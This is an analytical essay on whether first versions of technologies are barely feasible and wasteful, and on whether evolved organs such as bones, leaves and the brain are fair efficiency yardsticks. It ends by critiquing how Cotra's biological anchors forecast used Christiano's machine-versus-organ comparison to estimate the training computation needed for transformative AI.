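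The historical record gives weaker support to the claim that technologies are barely feasible when first built. The steamship, the lamp and the laser had little to spare on the requirement that mattered, and the first penicillin treatment had nothing to spare. But the cable, the transistor and the bomb each exceeded one obvious threshold by a factor of more than ten, while barely meeting or failing some other standard. An investigator can nearly always find a requirement that a first version just met, so a fair test has to specify which requirement was binding before the results are examined.

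### Devices that were efficient early

Electrical transformers and large generators are probably the best examples of machines that were efficient almost as soon as they were sold. A transformer changes the voltage of an alternating current, and the modern type dates from the mid-1880s. In 1891 engineers sent power about 175 kilometres from Lauffen to Frankfurt, and about three-quarters of it arrived. The power went through a generator, a transformer that raised the voltage, the line, and a second transformer that lowered it again. Each of the four must have been at least 75 percent efficient, and if they all lost the same share, each was about 93 percent efficient. Later engineers could therefore improve each one by only a few percent on average.

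One reason is that an inefficient transformer has no purpose. Suppose a line loses 30 percent of its power at the generator's own voltage. The loss falls with the square of the voltage, so raising the voltage tenfold cuts it to about 0.3 percent. But the power must now pass through two transformers. If each has efficiency *e*, they are worth having on this line only if

*e*² × 0.997 > 0.70,

which requires *e* to be above about 84 percent. A transformer just good enough to save power is already quite efficient. It could be barely feasible and still leave almost nothing for later engineers to improve.

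Heat also sets a minimum efficiency. A transformer that delivers 100 kilowatts at 50 percent efficiency must shed 100 kilowatts of heat, compared with about 5 kilowatts at 95 percent. Too much heat ruins the insulation. The problem gets worse with size because a larger machine has less surface area relative to its volume, so the builders of large generators had to limit losses just to keep the machines running.

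Both machines also had good theory behind them and started close to their maximum possible efficiency. Physicists had understood the principle since Michael Faraday's experiments of 1831, and engineers could calculate much of a design before building it. A generator that starts at 90 percent efficiency can never become more than about 1.1 times as efficient, because no device can exceed 100 percent. A lamp that gives 3 lumens per watt could in principle become about a hundred times better. The claim that early technologies are wasteful therefore applies best to devices that start far below their efficiency limit and can still work despite the waste.

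Transformers and generators are exceptions only when judged by their first commercial versions, which benefited from decades of earlier work. Faraday made a simple version of each in 1831, and their currents did little more than move a magnetic needle. Measured from then, both technologies took half a century to become efficient, so they fit the pattern as well as the laser does.

### How much the sample can show

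Three of Korzekwa's five examples are firsts across the Atlantic. That is a fixed distance that improving machines were bound to reach eventually, and if their range grew in small steps, the first to succeed had to succeed narrowly. An aircraft that barely crossed the Atlantic would have crossed the Irish Sea easily, but nobody would call it the first version for that task. Narrow success in such a case is partly a result of how the historian defined the milestone.

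This problem affects the other two claims less, because the definition of a crossing doesn't require the ship to be wasteful or the cable to be of little use. But selection by fame does affect them. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose half of all inventions start out poor and half start out good. Later, 40 percent of the poor ones improve greatly, but only 5 percent of the good ones do, because they have less room to improve. If half of the inventions that improve greatly become famous, and only 5 percent of the others do, about 76 percent of the famous ones started out poor. A list of celebrated inventions could therefore suggest a strong tendency to start out poor even if only half of all inventions did.

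Korzekwa's choice of cases may also favour premise 2, because he leaves out most record-breaking ships and buildings. That is reasonable if the subject is important new capabilities, but it excludes some long delays and so will make builders look quicker to act than they are. The Great Pyramid, for example, remained the tallest building for well over 3,000 years, although no engineering limit prevented later rulers from building higher.

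Eight cases would be too few even without these biases. If they were a random sample and six showed low initial value, the 95 percent confidence interval for the true share would run from about 35 to 97 percent. That range is compatible with both Korzekwa's "almost always" and "less than half the time". Reliably distinguishing a true share of 90 percent from one of 70 percent would take about 35 independent cases. The three crossings of one ocean probably count as fewer than three independent cases, because the later ones drew on the engineering of the earlier ones.

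A fair test would start from a list compiled for another purpose, such as all the patents of a given year or every new type of machine that a large organisation bought. The investigators would draw cases at random and keep the failures in the sample. For each case, someone who had not seen the performance figures would state the task, the binding requirement and the threshold. Others would then record the ratio of the first version's performance to the threshold, its efficiency on a named physical resource compared with the best version twenty years later, and the number of people who paid to use it in its first few years. Doing this for both the first demonstration and the first sale would show how much the answer depends on the meaning of "first".

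No study seems to have done all of this. The discontinuity study did not measure first versions against feasibility thresholds, Enos's figures cover only refining, and most experience curves start too late to include the first unit.

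## Whether evolved organisms are a fair yardstick

Historians can judge an early machine by the later machines that replaced it. A forecaster who compares it with a bird, a leaf or a brain also has to assume premise 4, that the organism is a mature design by the same measure. Organisms have had plenty of time to improve, but they may not have improved at what the engineer measures.

### What natural selection favours

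Natural selection favours variants that leave more descendants. Engineering measures such as work per joule matter only so far as they affect reproduction.

Suppose a mutation lets an organ do the same work with less energy. Let *f* be the organ's share of the animal's energy budget and *x* the fraction of the organ's energy that the mutation saves. Let *b* be the percentage gain in surviving offspring for each percent of the budget saved, and *c* the loss of offspring from the mutation's side effects. The mutation's overall advantage is then roughly

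*s* = *b f x* − *c*.

A mutation might save 10 percent of an organ's energy but have side effects that reduce the number of offspring by 0.5 percent. If *b* is 1 and the organ uses 20 percent of the animal's energy, the mutation has a 1.5 percent advantage and tends to spread. If the organ instead uses 1 percent, the mutation has a 0.4 percent disadvantage and tends to disappear. If food is unlimited, *b* is close to zero and the mutation tends to disappear from both organs, though an engineer who cared only about energy would adopt it in all these cases.

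Biologists have argued for decades about how close evolved organisms come to being optimal. In *The spandrels of San Marco and the Panglossian paradigm* (1979), Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin criticised their colleagues for breaking organisms into separate traits and proposing an adaptive story for each. Lewontin defined "adaptationism" as assuming, without further proof, that every aspect of an organism is an optimal solution to some problem. Dawkins, in *Constraints on Perfection*, at first doubted that anyone believed this in its extreme form.

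Under premise 4, organs can all be far from optimal and still make a good yardstick, as long as they fall short of the best possible design by a similar factor. But that design is the best that any engineer could build from any material, so an organ may be the best that a living body could grow and still fall far short of it.

### Spare capacity

Engineers build a bridge to bear more than its expected load, and organs have spare capacity too. The biologist Robert McNeill Alexander applied the engineer's safety factor to skeletons in the early 1980s, and Jared Diamond extended it to physiology in 1991. Hicks and Wang, in *Safety factors as a ‘design’ principle of animal form and function*, define the safety factor as capacity divided by load. For a bone, this is the load that would break it divided by the largest load it has to bear. For the gut, it is the fastest rate at which it can absorb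 a nutrient divided by the normal rate. A factor of 2 therefore gives a gut a somewhat smaller safety margin than a bone, because the gut uses some of its spare capacity for ordinary large meals.

Diamond and Hammond (1992), in *The matches, achieved by natural selection, between biological capacities and their natural loads*, report that nutrient transporters in the small intestine can typically carry about twice what the diet supplies. Bones have a similar margin. *Estimating three-dimensional outflow and pressure gradients within the human eye* cites Andrew Biewener's finding that their safety factors against fracture are about 2 to 4. The factor is about 2 for a hopping rat, a jumping horse and a charging elephant.

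The margins of plants vary more. *Longevity of System Functions in Biology and Biomimetics* gives a safety factor of about 1.85 for garlic stalks grown outdoors and 1.11 for stalks grown in a greenhouse, where there was no wind. A quaking aspen can bear 2.4 times its own weight at age 20 and 5.1 times at age 80. Across organs in general, capacities typically exceed loads by a factor of 1.2 to 10.

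Alexander and Diamond both pictured load and capacity as two bell curves, with failures where they overlap. Suppose the load on a bone averages 100 units with a standard deviation of 30, and bone strength has a standard deviation of 10 percent of its average. If the average strength is 150 units, a random load breaks a random bone about one time in 15. At 200 units the rate falls to about one in 360, and at 250 to about one in 16,000. Each addition of 50 units needs a similar amount of extra bone but prevents far fewer fractures than the one before. At some point the extra weight harms the animal more than the fractures would.

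Half of a typical bone would seem unnecessary if judged only by the average load, but machines have safety factors too. Design codes that use a single factor usually set it between 2 and 4, about the same as for bones. Safety factors distort the comparison between a machine and an organ only when they differ, as they would between an aspen and a passenger lift, whose cable must be able to hold 12 times the weight of the full car.

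Some organs also exceed one requirement because they have to meet another. Most mammalian tendons could bear at least eight times the greatest force their muscles can produce. A thinner tendon would still be strong enough, but it would stretch more, and the animal would have less control over its limbs. Kangaroos use some of their tendons as springs, which have to stretch, and those tendons have safety factors of only about 2 or 3.

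Evolution can also move an organ away from the engineer's optimum when errors in one direction do more harm than errors in the other. In the human lung, each airway divides into two smaller ones. A model described in *Don't Fall Off the Adaptation Cliff* predicts that each branch should be 0.7937 times as wide and as long as the one before, but the measured ratio is about 0.847. After ten divisions, the real airways are nearly twice as wide as the model predicts. Wide airways leave less room for absorbing oxygen, while narrow ones make breathing harder. If airways that are too narrow do more harm than airways that are too wide, and people's airways vary, it is safer for the average to be wider than the optimum.

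In 1981, C. Richard Taylor and Ewald Weibel proposed that an animal builds and maintains no more structure than it needs, a hypothesis they called symmorphosis. If so, every part of the system that carries oxygen from the lungs to the muscles should have the same capacity, with very little to spare. Weibel, Taylor and Hoppeler (1991), in *The concept of symmorphosis*, argue that the hypothesis is strict enough to refute, unlike anecdotes about how economical nature is.

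To test it, the group compared athletic animals, such as dogs and horses, with less athletic ones of similar size, such as goats and cattle. The athletic animals can use about two and a half times as much oxygen per kilogram. Their hearts and mitochondria, the parts of cells that use oxygen, were larger roughly in proportion. Their lungs were not proportionally larger, so the less athletic animals seem to have more lung than they need.

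Later tests in people also found mismatches. *Evidence of a metabolic reserve in the skeletal muscle of elderly people* found that elderly people's mitochondria could use more oxygen than their blood delivered. In endurance athletes, by contrast, mitochondria seem to limit how much oxygen the athletes can use, according to a study cited in *Effects of high-intensity interval training with hyperbaric oxygen*.

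*Coevolution of body size and metabolic rate in vertebrates* describes a compromise that some critics prefer, in which an organism's parts need only match adequately, and a part that is too large now may later become the bottleneck. On this evidence, symmorphosis is a fair approximation but not an exact rule. Spare capacity usually makes an organ look wasteful by a factor of two or three, and seldom by more than ten.

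### Bodies that build and repair themselves

A factory can smelt aluminium at over 900 degrees Celsius and bolt the finished wing to an aeroplane. A bird has to grow its wing at body temperature from what it eats, and stay alive at every intermediate stage. These constraints rule out many designs, including nearly all those that need pure metals or very hot parts. Engineers can therefore get much more power per kilogram than muscle provides. The constraints have less effect on work per joule of fuel, because muscle turns chemical energy directly into motion and doesn't need the high temperatures of a heat engine.

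Living tissue also has to repair itself. When researchers repeatedly stretched tendon from a dead wallaby's tail with a load well below its breaking strength, it snapped after fewer than 40,000 cycles, or about two hours. A living wallaby uses its tendons for years, presumably because its cells repair the damage. In bright light, a leaf has to replace one of the central proteins in photosynthesis about every half hour. This maintenance reduces peak performance but keeps the tissue working, and an engineer who measured only peak performance would miss that benefit.

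The energy counted also differs. An engine's fuel efficiency usually leaves out the energy used to make the engine, whereas an animal's lifetime food includes the energy for its growth. If an animal's muscles turn 20 percent of their energy into work, but 30 percent of its food goes into growth and repair, its efficiency measured against all its food is 14 percent. That correction is less than a factor of two, but it could be much larger for a machine that takes a lot of energy to make and does little work.

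### Layouts that evolution cannot start again

Engineers can abandon a design and start again, but a species can change only by steps that leave each generation able to survive and reproduce. *Paleomimetics* cites the biologist François Jacob's description of nature as a tinkerer that adapts what already exists. The nerve that controls a giraffe's voice box runs from the brain down the neck, loops around an artery near the heart and comes back up, a detour of several metres. In fish, the equivalent nerve takes a direct route past the gills. As necks grew longer, a slightly longer nerve was easier to evolve at each step than a new route.

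Such absurd-looking layouts may waste very little. A few extra metres of thin nerve use a negligible share of a giraffe's energy. *Explanations for failures in designed and evolved systems* counts a feature as a design deficiency only if a more robust alternative would not reduce performance or increase costs. The giraffe's nerve seems to qualify, but it is little evidence of how efficiently a giraffe runs. Judging whether an inherited layout makes an organism an unfair yardstick requires measuring how much of the named resource the layout wastes.

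### Losses too small for selection to remove

Chance also affects which mutations spread, especially in small populations. The evolutionary biologist Michael Lynch argues that selection therefore stops improving a trait at a "drift barrier", where the benefit of further improvement is so small that chance outweighs it. In a population of *N* breeding individuals, the barrier is a selective advantage of roughly 1/(2*N*). For humans, whose long-term effective population was about 10,000, that is about 0.005 percent.

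Suppose a gene can take an economical form or a wasteful one, and mutations turn each into the other equally often. Over a long time, the odds that the economical form prevails are about

*e*^(4*Ns*) to 1.

If the wasteful form of a gene adds 0.1 percent to the energy use of an organ that takes 1 percent of the body's energy, *s* is about 0.00001. In a population (*N*) of 10,000, the odds are then only about 1.5 to 1 in favor of the efficient form. If 1,000 such genes affect the organ, about 400 will be in the wasteful form, and together they will raise the organ's energy use by about 50 percent. In a population of a million, practically none would be in the wasteful form.

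The organ's share of the body's energy matters just as much. If the same organ used 20 percent of that energy, the odds would be about 3,000 to 1, and a population of 10,000 would be enough to keep nearly all the genes efficient. Drift should therefore waste little energy in a large organ that uses a lot of it. It could waste more if mutations made genes wasteful more often than efficient, which seems likely because a random change is more likely to damage a mechanism than to improve it.

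Lynch's best evidence is that mutation rates tend to be higher in species with smaller effective populations. That supports the general idea but doesn't measure how much energy a typical organ wastes. Spare capacity may add to the problem. *Maladaptation and the Paradox of Robustness in Evolution* explains that when a body can tolerate defects, selection removes harmful mutations more slowly. For example, a gut with twice the capacity it needs would hardly be affected if one of its transporters worked 5 percent more slowly.

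### Photosynthesis

Leaves are inefficient by the measure an energy engineer would choose, the fraction of the energy in sunlight that they store. Good crops store about 1 percent over a year, whereas solar panels that split water to make hydrogen can store around 10 percent.

Xin-Guang Zhu, Stephen Long and Donald Ort calculated in 2008 how plants lose the energy in sunlight. For most plants at 30 degrees, about 51 of every 100 units of energy are at wavelengths that photosynthesis can't use. Another 5 reflect off the leaf or pass through it, and 7 turn to heat when pigments absorb the light. Making sugar loses about 25 more, which leaves about 12 or 13. Photorespiration, a wasteful side reaction, uses 6 of those, and the plant's own respiration uses 2. The theoretical maximum efficiency is therefore about 4.6 percent. The highest efficiency anyone had recorded for such plants over a whole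 growing season was about 2.4 percent.

All four reasons for falling short seem to contribute. Photorespiration happens because rubisco, the enzyme that captures carbon dioxide, sometimes captures oxygen by mistake. Rubisco evolved when the air contained little oxygen, so the mistake hardly mattered, but plants still depend on it billions of years later. Some plants, including maize, have evolved a way to concentrate carbon dioxide around the enzyme, which raises the theoretical maximum efficiency to about 6 percent. Rubisco may also be less flawed than it looks, because versions that make fewer mistakes tend to work more slowly.

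Leaves also protect themselves from bright light by turning excess energy into heat, and they take minutes to stop when a cloud passes over. In 2016 a team led by the University of Illinois changed three genes in tobacco so that the leaves adjusted faster, and the plants grew about 15 percent larger in the field. In 2019 another group at the same university gave tobacco a way to deal with photorespiration that uses less energy, and reported gains of more than 40 percent. These experiments are good evidence that evolution left room for improvement on the engineer's measure, but they don't show that it left room for improvement in fitness, because plants in a farmer's field are fertilised and don't have to compete with wild plants.

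Competition may even favour waste. The top leaves of many plants absorb far more light in full sun than they can use. A farmer might get more sugar per hectare from paler plants, because more light would reach the lower leaves. But selection favours the plant that leaves more seeds than its neighbours, and a single pale plant would lose light to the darker plants around it.

A leaf in full sun usually has too little water, nitrogen or carbon dioxide to use all the light it receives. Light is abundant for it, as for a solar panel, so there is little reason to use it efficiently. In dim light, the same machinery is much more efficient. When experimenters supply plenty of carbon dioxide, healthy leaves of many species need about 9.4 absorbed photons to capture each molecule of it, compared with a theoretical minimum of about 8. A leaf can therefore be within 20 percent of its limit or far below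 it, depending on the light and on the measure.

### When scarce energy makes organs economical

Defenders of premise 4 can reply that energy is scarce for most wild animals. Finding food is slow and risky, and an animal that needs less of it can have more offspring or survive a longer famine. Efficiency would then be a good proxy for fitness, even though selection doesn't favour it for its own sake. Diamond thought selection against waste was strong. Hicks and Wang quote his observation that many capacities vary by no more than 20 percent between individuals of a wild species, as one would expect if animals far above or below the average did badly.

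The brain is probably the best case for this reply. It makes up about 2 percent of a person's weight but uses about 20 percent of the body's energy at rest. In the earlier formula, a saving in the brain is worth twenty times as much as the same percentage saving in an organ that uses 1 percent.

Neurons do seem economical in several ways. A neuron sends a signal by letting sodium ions in through its membrane, and later uses energy to pump them out. The minimum it must let in is the amount needed to change the voltage across the membrane. Early measurements on the giant nerve fibre of the squid suggested that a signal used about four times this minimum. In 2009 Henrik Alle, Arnd Roth and Jörg Geiger measured nerve fibres in the rat's hippocampus and found that a signal used only about 1.3 times the minimum.

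The difference makes sense because a squid uses its giant fibre for emergency escapes. The signal has to be fast but is rarely sent, so the squid would gain little if each one used less energy. Some of the mammalian neurons that fire fastest also use about twice the minimum energy.

Animals also lose neural tissue when it stops being useful. Some populations of the Mexican cavefish live in complete darkness and have no eyes. Damian Moran and colleagues estimated in 2015 that eyes and the brain tissue that serves them would use about 15 percent of a one-gram fish's resting energy, and about 5 percent of a larger fish's. Saving energy may not be the only reason the fish lost their eyes, but savings that large are far above any drift barrier.

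However, an efficient neuron can still use far more energy than the physical minimum. In 1998, Simon Laughlin and colleagues measured the energy used to send signals in the blowfly's eye. Passing one bit of information across a synapse, the junction between two nerve cells, took about 10,000 molecules of ATP, the cell's energy carrier. That is about 300,000 times the theoretical minimum for erasing a bit at body temperature. No machine that has to be fast and reliable comes close to that minimum either, so it is a poor standard. But the gap shows that the figure of 1.3 times the minimum sodium measures how efficient a neuron is as a nerve fibre, not how efficient a different kind of device could be.

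Energy efficiency is therefore a good proxy for fitness in organs that use much of an animal's energy, in species that are often short of food and have large enough populations. The organ must also have done its job long enough for selection to have worked on it, and the engineer has to measure the resource that was scarce. Hearts, flight muscles and much of the brain probably qualify. A leaf in full sun doesn't qualify if the engineer measures its use of light, but it might if the measure is sugar produced per litre of water.

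Even if the brain is a good proxy for energy efficiency, it may be a poor one for computation. Forecasters usually measure the brain's work in FLOP, but selection acted on its use of energy, space and time. If an operation takes a neuron very little energy, the brain may perform many that an engineer would leave out. Brette, in *What is computational neuroscience?*, asks what criterion evolution could have optimised a brain for. Without an answer, we can't say how close the brain is to the optimum on any measure, including FLOP per task.

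### How much the band widens

Let *M* be the machine's shortfall from the best possible design and *O* the organ's, both in orders of magnitude. A machine that is 1,000 times worse than the best design has an *M* of 3, and an organ that is ten times worse has an *O* of 1. The formula for the gap to biology, *G*, then becomes

log₁₀ *G* = *M* − *O*,

so in this example *G* is 100. If every organ fell short by a factor of ten, premise 4 would still work. All the gaps would be ten times smaller than the machines' own shortfalls, and a forecaster who took the typical gap from past cases would already have allowed for this. The problem is that organs differ.

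Suppose first machines vary around their typical shortfall with a standard deviation of 0.5 orders of magnitude, and organs vary independently around theirs with a standard deviation of 1. Independent variations add as squares, so the standard deviation of the gap is

√(0.5² + 1²) ≈ 1.1.

With a bell curve, 95 percent of machines would be within a factor of about 10 of their typical shortfall, while the same share of gaps would be within a factor of about 150 of the typical gap. The range is this much wider even if every premise about builders is true. Knowing more about the builders would hardly narrow this range, since halving the variation among machines to 0.25 would reduce the spread of the gap only from about 1.12 to 1.03.

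These numbers are invented, and a standard deviation of 1 for organs may be too pessimistic. If organs differed only in spare capacity, 0.3 might be closer, and the spread would be about 0.6. Judging by leaves, some organs seem to fall much further short than that, at least on measures that mattered little to fitness. Choosing organs for which the measure mattered would narrow the band but also leave fewer cases to learn from.

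The shortfalls of engineers and evolution may also be correlated. If a task is hard because many parts interact, both may do badly at it, and their shortfalls would partly cancel. With a correlation of 0.5, the spread falls from 1.1 to about 0.9. But there could equally be tasks that suit engineers and not evolution, such as anything that needs hot metal, and those would widen the spread again.

For a forecast about AI, the brain's efficiency matters more than the average organ's. Selection for economy may have made the brain three times as efficient as a typical organ, relative to the best possible design. If so, a forecaster who used the typical gap between an organ and the first comparable machine would underestimate the resources the first brain-like machine needs by a factor of three. If the brain is unusually wasteful, the forecaster would overestimate them.

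### Whether the human brain is itself a first version

The philosopher Nick Bostrom suggests in *Superintelligence* (2014) that humans are probably the least intelligent species capable of starting a technological civilization. He thinks that humans filled that role because they got there first, and that they are not especially well adapted to it. If he is right, the human brain is a barely sufficient first version, and premise 4 looks doubtful for the organ that matters most to AI forecasters.

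Bostrom's suggestion relies on the same reasoning about small steps that supports premise 2. Brain size in the human lineage roughly tripled in about three million years. At that average rate, it would grow by only about 12 percent in 300,000 years, roughly how long *Homo sapiens* has existed. If intelligence rose just as gradually, the first species to pass the threshold would still have been close to it when it began to farm and build cities.

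But people had brains of about the modern size long before farming began, about 12,000 years ago. They may have been intelligent enough much earlier but lacked a stable climate, dense populations or enough accumulated knowledge. In that case, the margin could be larger than Bostrom supposes. With only one technological civilization to study, nobody can tell whether a somewhat less intelligent species would eventually have built one.

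Jacob Cannell, who writes about AI and neuroscience, objects to the idea that the brain is a rough draft. He argues that the human brain is a scaled-up primate brain, which is a variation on a mammalian design about 100 million years old. On his account, evolution recently changed little except the brain's size and the length of childhood, and language explains most of what sets humans apart. Neuron counts support part of this, since a human brain has about 86 billion neurons, close to the number expected for a primate brain of its size.

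Cannell also thinks that brains may have reached a plateau. In an online discussion, someone suggested that the width of the birth canal limits human brains, so larger ones might be better. Cannell replied that elephants and whales have much more room, yet their brains levelled off at a broadly similar number of neurons. An African elephant has about three times as many neurons as a person, though nearly all of them are in the cerebellum, a region that helps to coordinate movement. A plateau could mean that bigger brains stop being useful, or only that they no longer help animals to leave more offspring. The second possibility would tell an engineer little about how intelligent a brain could become.

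Bostrom and Cannell can both be right, because Bostrom's remark concerns capability and Cannell's reply mostly concerns efficiency. The first aeroplane to cross the Atlantic barely managed it, but it used engines that others had refined for years. Similarly, the first brain capable of science could have been barely capable of it, even though its neurons were already very economical. If so, human intelligence is not a natural limit, and a machine could exceed it without being more efficient than the brain.

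The brain's efficiency also depends on the task. Animals have needed to see and move for hundreds of millions of years, so selection has had time to refine how brains do both. The roboticist Hans Moravec pointed out in 1988 that abstract thought is a far more recent ability, which people have yet to master. A brain running at 20 watts uses about 600 joules if it takes 30 seconds to multiply two four-digit numbers, while a pocket calculator uses a tiny fraction of that. Most of those 600 joules keep the brain alive and ready for other things, and the rest power neurons that evolved for other purposes.

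Vision is therefore a better test of the brain's efficiency than arithmetic, and tasks such as programming or proving theorems may fall between the two. An estimate of the brain's total computation shows how much a person has available, but a skill that is recent in evolutionary terms may require far less.

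## How the argument was used to forecast the computation AI needs

In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), Ajeya Cotra used an estimate of the brain's computation to forecast when transformative AI would arrive. She explains on the AXRP podcast episode *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021) that she was estimating the cost of training a single model. Many copies of that model, put to work everywhere, would change the world as much as the industrial revolution did.

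Cotra assumed that such a model would need about ten times as much computation per second as a human brain. Cotra supported this partly with a short comparison of machines with organs by the AI researcher Paul Christiano.

### Christiano's comparison of machines with organs

Christiano compared machines, mostly from around 2018, with organs and organisms that do similar work. He concluded that machines typically need 100 to 1,000 times as much energy or mass for the same performance. Manufacturing costs differed by a further factor of 100 to 10,000. He found the gap surprisingly small and consistent. He converted manufacturing costs to energy at 5 cents per kilowatt-hour, so the energy figures for manufacturing include wages and research costs.

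| Machine | Measure | Gap in orders of magnitude | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dialysis machine | Energy to run | 3 worse | About 170 watts on average, against a guess of 0.5 for the kidneys |
| Artificial heart | Energy to run | 1 to 2 worse | Well under 50 watts, against 2.5 |
| Solar panel | Efficiency at capturing sunlight | 1 better | Panels do somewhat better than plants |
| Solar panel | Time to repay its energy cost | 4 worse | About 4,000 days, against half a day for the fastest-growing water plants |
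| Chemical energy storage | Time to repay its energy cost | 2 worse | About 20,000 hours to store electricity as liquefied gas, against 12 for a liver storing fat |
| V100 computer chip | FLOP per joule | 1 to 2 worse | 50 trillion FLOP per second on 300 watts, against perhaps 1,000 trillion on 20 watts for a brain |
| V100 computer chip | Energy cost of making it | 4 worse | $60,000 of chips, against about 2 kilowatt-hours in a brain's tissue |
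| Camera sensor | Performance for a given power | 3 to 4 worse | A sensor from 2003, against the human eye |
| Locomotion | Energy to run | 2 worse | No calculation |

The dialysis row shows how rough these estimates are. A dialysis machine draws 2 to 3 kilowatts, and a patient uses it for about ten hours a week, so it averages 120 to 180 watts. The body uses about 80 watts, and the kidneys make up about 0.5 percent of its mass, so Christiano guessed that they use about half a watt. By that estimate, the machine uses 240 to 360 times as much energy as the kidneys, or about 2.5 orders of magnitude more, but he entered 3 in the table.

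But kidneys use far more energy than most tissue of the same weight. Physiologists usually put their share of the body's resting energy at 7 or 8 percent, or about 6 watts, which cuts the ratio to between 20 and 30. Dialysis also replaces only about a tenth of what healthy kidneys do, which raises the ratio for the same amount of blood cleaning back to 200 or 300. Christiano's estimate still holds, but only because these two corrections, each about a factor of ten, happen to cancel.

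Other rows have similar problems. A payback time of 20,000 hours is about 1,700 times as long as one of 12 hours, so the storage gap should be 3 by Christiano's own figures. He thought this comparison was unfair to human engineers, though. His notes put the chip's manufacturing gap at around 5, not 4. For locomotion he listed only some starting facts, such as that one robot arm weighs 20 kilograms and lifts 5, while a human arm weighs 4 kilograms and lifts 20. He said the whole exercise needed a more representative sample.

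The gaps also vary more than his summary suggests. Six rows compare how well the machines run, not the cost of making them. If we take the middle of each range, those six gaps average about 1.8 orders of magnitude, with a standard deviation of about 1.6. If such gaps, measured in orders of magnitude, followed a bell curve with that spread, 95 percent would be within a factor of about 1,200 of the typical gap. Without the solar panel, that factor falls to about 60. Six rough estimates are too few to establish how much such gaps vary, but they don't show that the variation is small.

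### Current machines and missing organs

The clustering claim is about the first machines to reach parity, but Christiano mostly compared organisms with mature machines. His notes on history show how much a machine's maturity can matter. In 2000, a Celeron processor performed about 500 million FLOP per second on 20 watts. The V100 chip performed about 6,700 times as many FLOP per joule, although Christiano thought the real improvement was closer to a factor of 1,000. If so, the gap between computers and the brain would have been 4 to 5 orders of magnitude in 2000, instead of the 1 to 2 in 2018. At Christiano's rate of one order of magnitude every five years, the 2018 gap would close in seven or eight years.

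AI Impacts planned a study that would have been more relevant to the forecast. It would have compared the first human designs to match evolution's performance with evolution's best designs, by how much energy or mass each used.

Christiano's sample also leaves out machines nobody tried to build. He notes that an artificial organ a hundred times less efficient than the natural one would often be useless to a patient, so such organs attract little investment. Suppose the gaps for all organs are spread evenly between 0 and 6 orders of magnitude, but nobody builds a machine with a gap above 4. The machines that exist would have an average gap of 2, while the average for all organs would be 3.

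This selection matters little for predicting the efficiency of machines that people build. A machine that is too wasteful never becomes a first version, as premise 1 implies. But Cotra wanted to know how much computation a transformative model would take with the methods of 2020, whether or not anyone could afford it. Leaving out the largest gaps makes that estimate too low.

### From the brain to a transformative model

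Cotra started from Joe Carlsmith's investigation of how much computation would match the human brain, which he carried out for Open Philanthropy, the foundation where she worked. Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts and considered four ways to make the estimate. Cotra's central estimate for the brain was 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. For a transformative model, she used a distribution centred on about 10¹⁶ and allowed for an error of about three orders of magnitude in either direction.

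Cotra describes the increase as a "relatively modest constant factor" that reflects "qualitative considerations" about how sophisticated AI architectures seemed in 2020. Scott Alexander writes in *Biological Anchors* (Astral Codex Ten, 2022) that the increase rests on Christiano's table and on a comparison of AI systems with animals whose brains seem to perform a similar amount of computation. For example, DeepMind's system for playing the video game StarCraft used about as much computation as a honeybee's brain, and Cotra thought the two seemed about equally impressive. Alexander did not know what to make of this, and it is hard to compare a bee's abilities with those of a StarCraft player.

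The two grounds suggest different adjustments. Cotra reads Christiano's table as showing a gap of 1 to 3 orders of magnitude in running energy, which would suggest a factor of about 100. If an AI system is as capable as an animal that uses the same amount of computation, no adjustment is needed, which is a factor of 1. A factor of ten is halfway between 1 and 100 on a logarithmic scale, but Cotra presents it as a judgement, not the result of a formula.

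There is also a mismatch of units. Christiano's gap is mostly about energy or mass, whereas Cotra needed a ratio of FLOP. For a computer and a brain that do the same task, the two are related by

energy ratio = (ratio of FLOP per task) × (ratio of energy per FLOP).

If the typical energy gap is 2.5 orders of magnitude, and the chip accounts for 1.5 of those, the remaining gap in FLOP per task is a factor of ten. Christiano attributed about one order of magnitude to structuring the computation to make it easier to program. This makes Cotra's number look reasonable, but the calculation assumes that computers have the same overall gap as dialysis machines and cameras.

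So the first-version argument accounts for only part of the adjustment. Cotra's model is an early design because researchers would have to produce it within two to five years, starting from what they knew in 2020. But her factor rests on a loose pattern across technologies and on her impression of how AI systems compared with animals, which at least concerns AI directly. It does not depend on how inefficient a model customers would tolerate, or on how quickly builders would act once a model became possible.

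### What the factor of ten does

Cotra estimated the computation needed for training with the formula

training FLOP = *F* × *H* × *K* × *P*^*α*.

*F* is the computation the model performs per subjective second, which is the time it takes to do what a person does in one second. *P* is the number of parameters, or adjustable values, in the model. *H* is the horizon length, roughly how many subjective seconds must pass before feedback shows whether the model acted well. The model needs *K* × *P*^*α* periods of experience, each *H* subjective seconds long. Cotra took *K* to be about 1,700 and *α* to be about 0.8, based on existing AI systems.

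As an example, she considered a model that could learn a new video game as quickly as a person. She guessed that it would need 10¹¹ FLOP per subjective second, 3 billion parameters and a horizon of one hour, or 3,600 seconds. The formula gives about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which would cost $200 million at her price of 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar.

If the model has to be ten times as large, the cost rises by more than a factor of ten. Cotra assumed that the number of parameters grows in proportion to the computation per second, at about one parameter for every 30 FLOP. A tenfold increase in *F* therefore also increases *P* tenfold, and the total rises by a factor of

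10 × 10^*α* = 10^(1 + *α*).

With an *α* of 0.8, the larger model needs about 6.3 times as much experience. It also performs ten times as much computation in each second of training, so training it takes about 63 times as much computation in total. The video-game model would then cost about $13 billion.

How long the larger requirement delays a transformative model depends on how fast effective compute grows. Effective compute is the computation available for training, adjusted for improvements in algorithms. In February 2026 Alexander reviewed the forecast in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* and compared the growth that Cotra had assumed, a factor of 3.6 a year, with an observed factor of 10.7. The delay in years is

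log(63) / log(yearly growth),

which gives about 3.2 years at the assumed rate and 1.7 years at the observed one. The exact value of *α* makes little difference. If it were 1, the requirement would rise by a factor of 100, and the delay at the assumed rate would be 3.6 years.

A different reading of Christiano's table would matter more. If Cotra had applied his typical gap of 2.5 orders of magnitude directly to FLOP, the requirement would have risen by a factor of about 32,000, making the forecast date 8.1 years later at the assumed rate and 4.4 years later at the observed one. Her own uncertainty was larger still, since an error of three orders of magnitude in *F* and *P* moves the date by nearly ten years at the assumed rate, or about five at the observed one.

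The full factor of 63 applies to the hypotheses in which a transformative model resembles a scaled-up 2020 neural network. Cotra gave those a combined probability of 65 percent. She gave 10 percent to a hypothesis that sets the number of parameters by the size of the human genome. *P* doesn't change under that hypothesis, so a tenfold increase in *F* multiplies the total by only ten.

### Counting the same inefficiency twice

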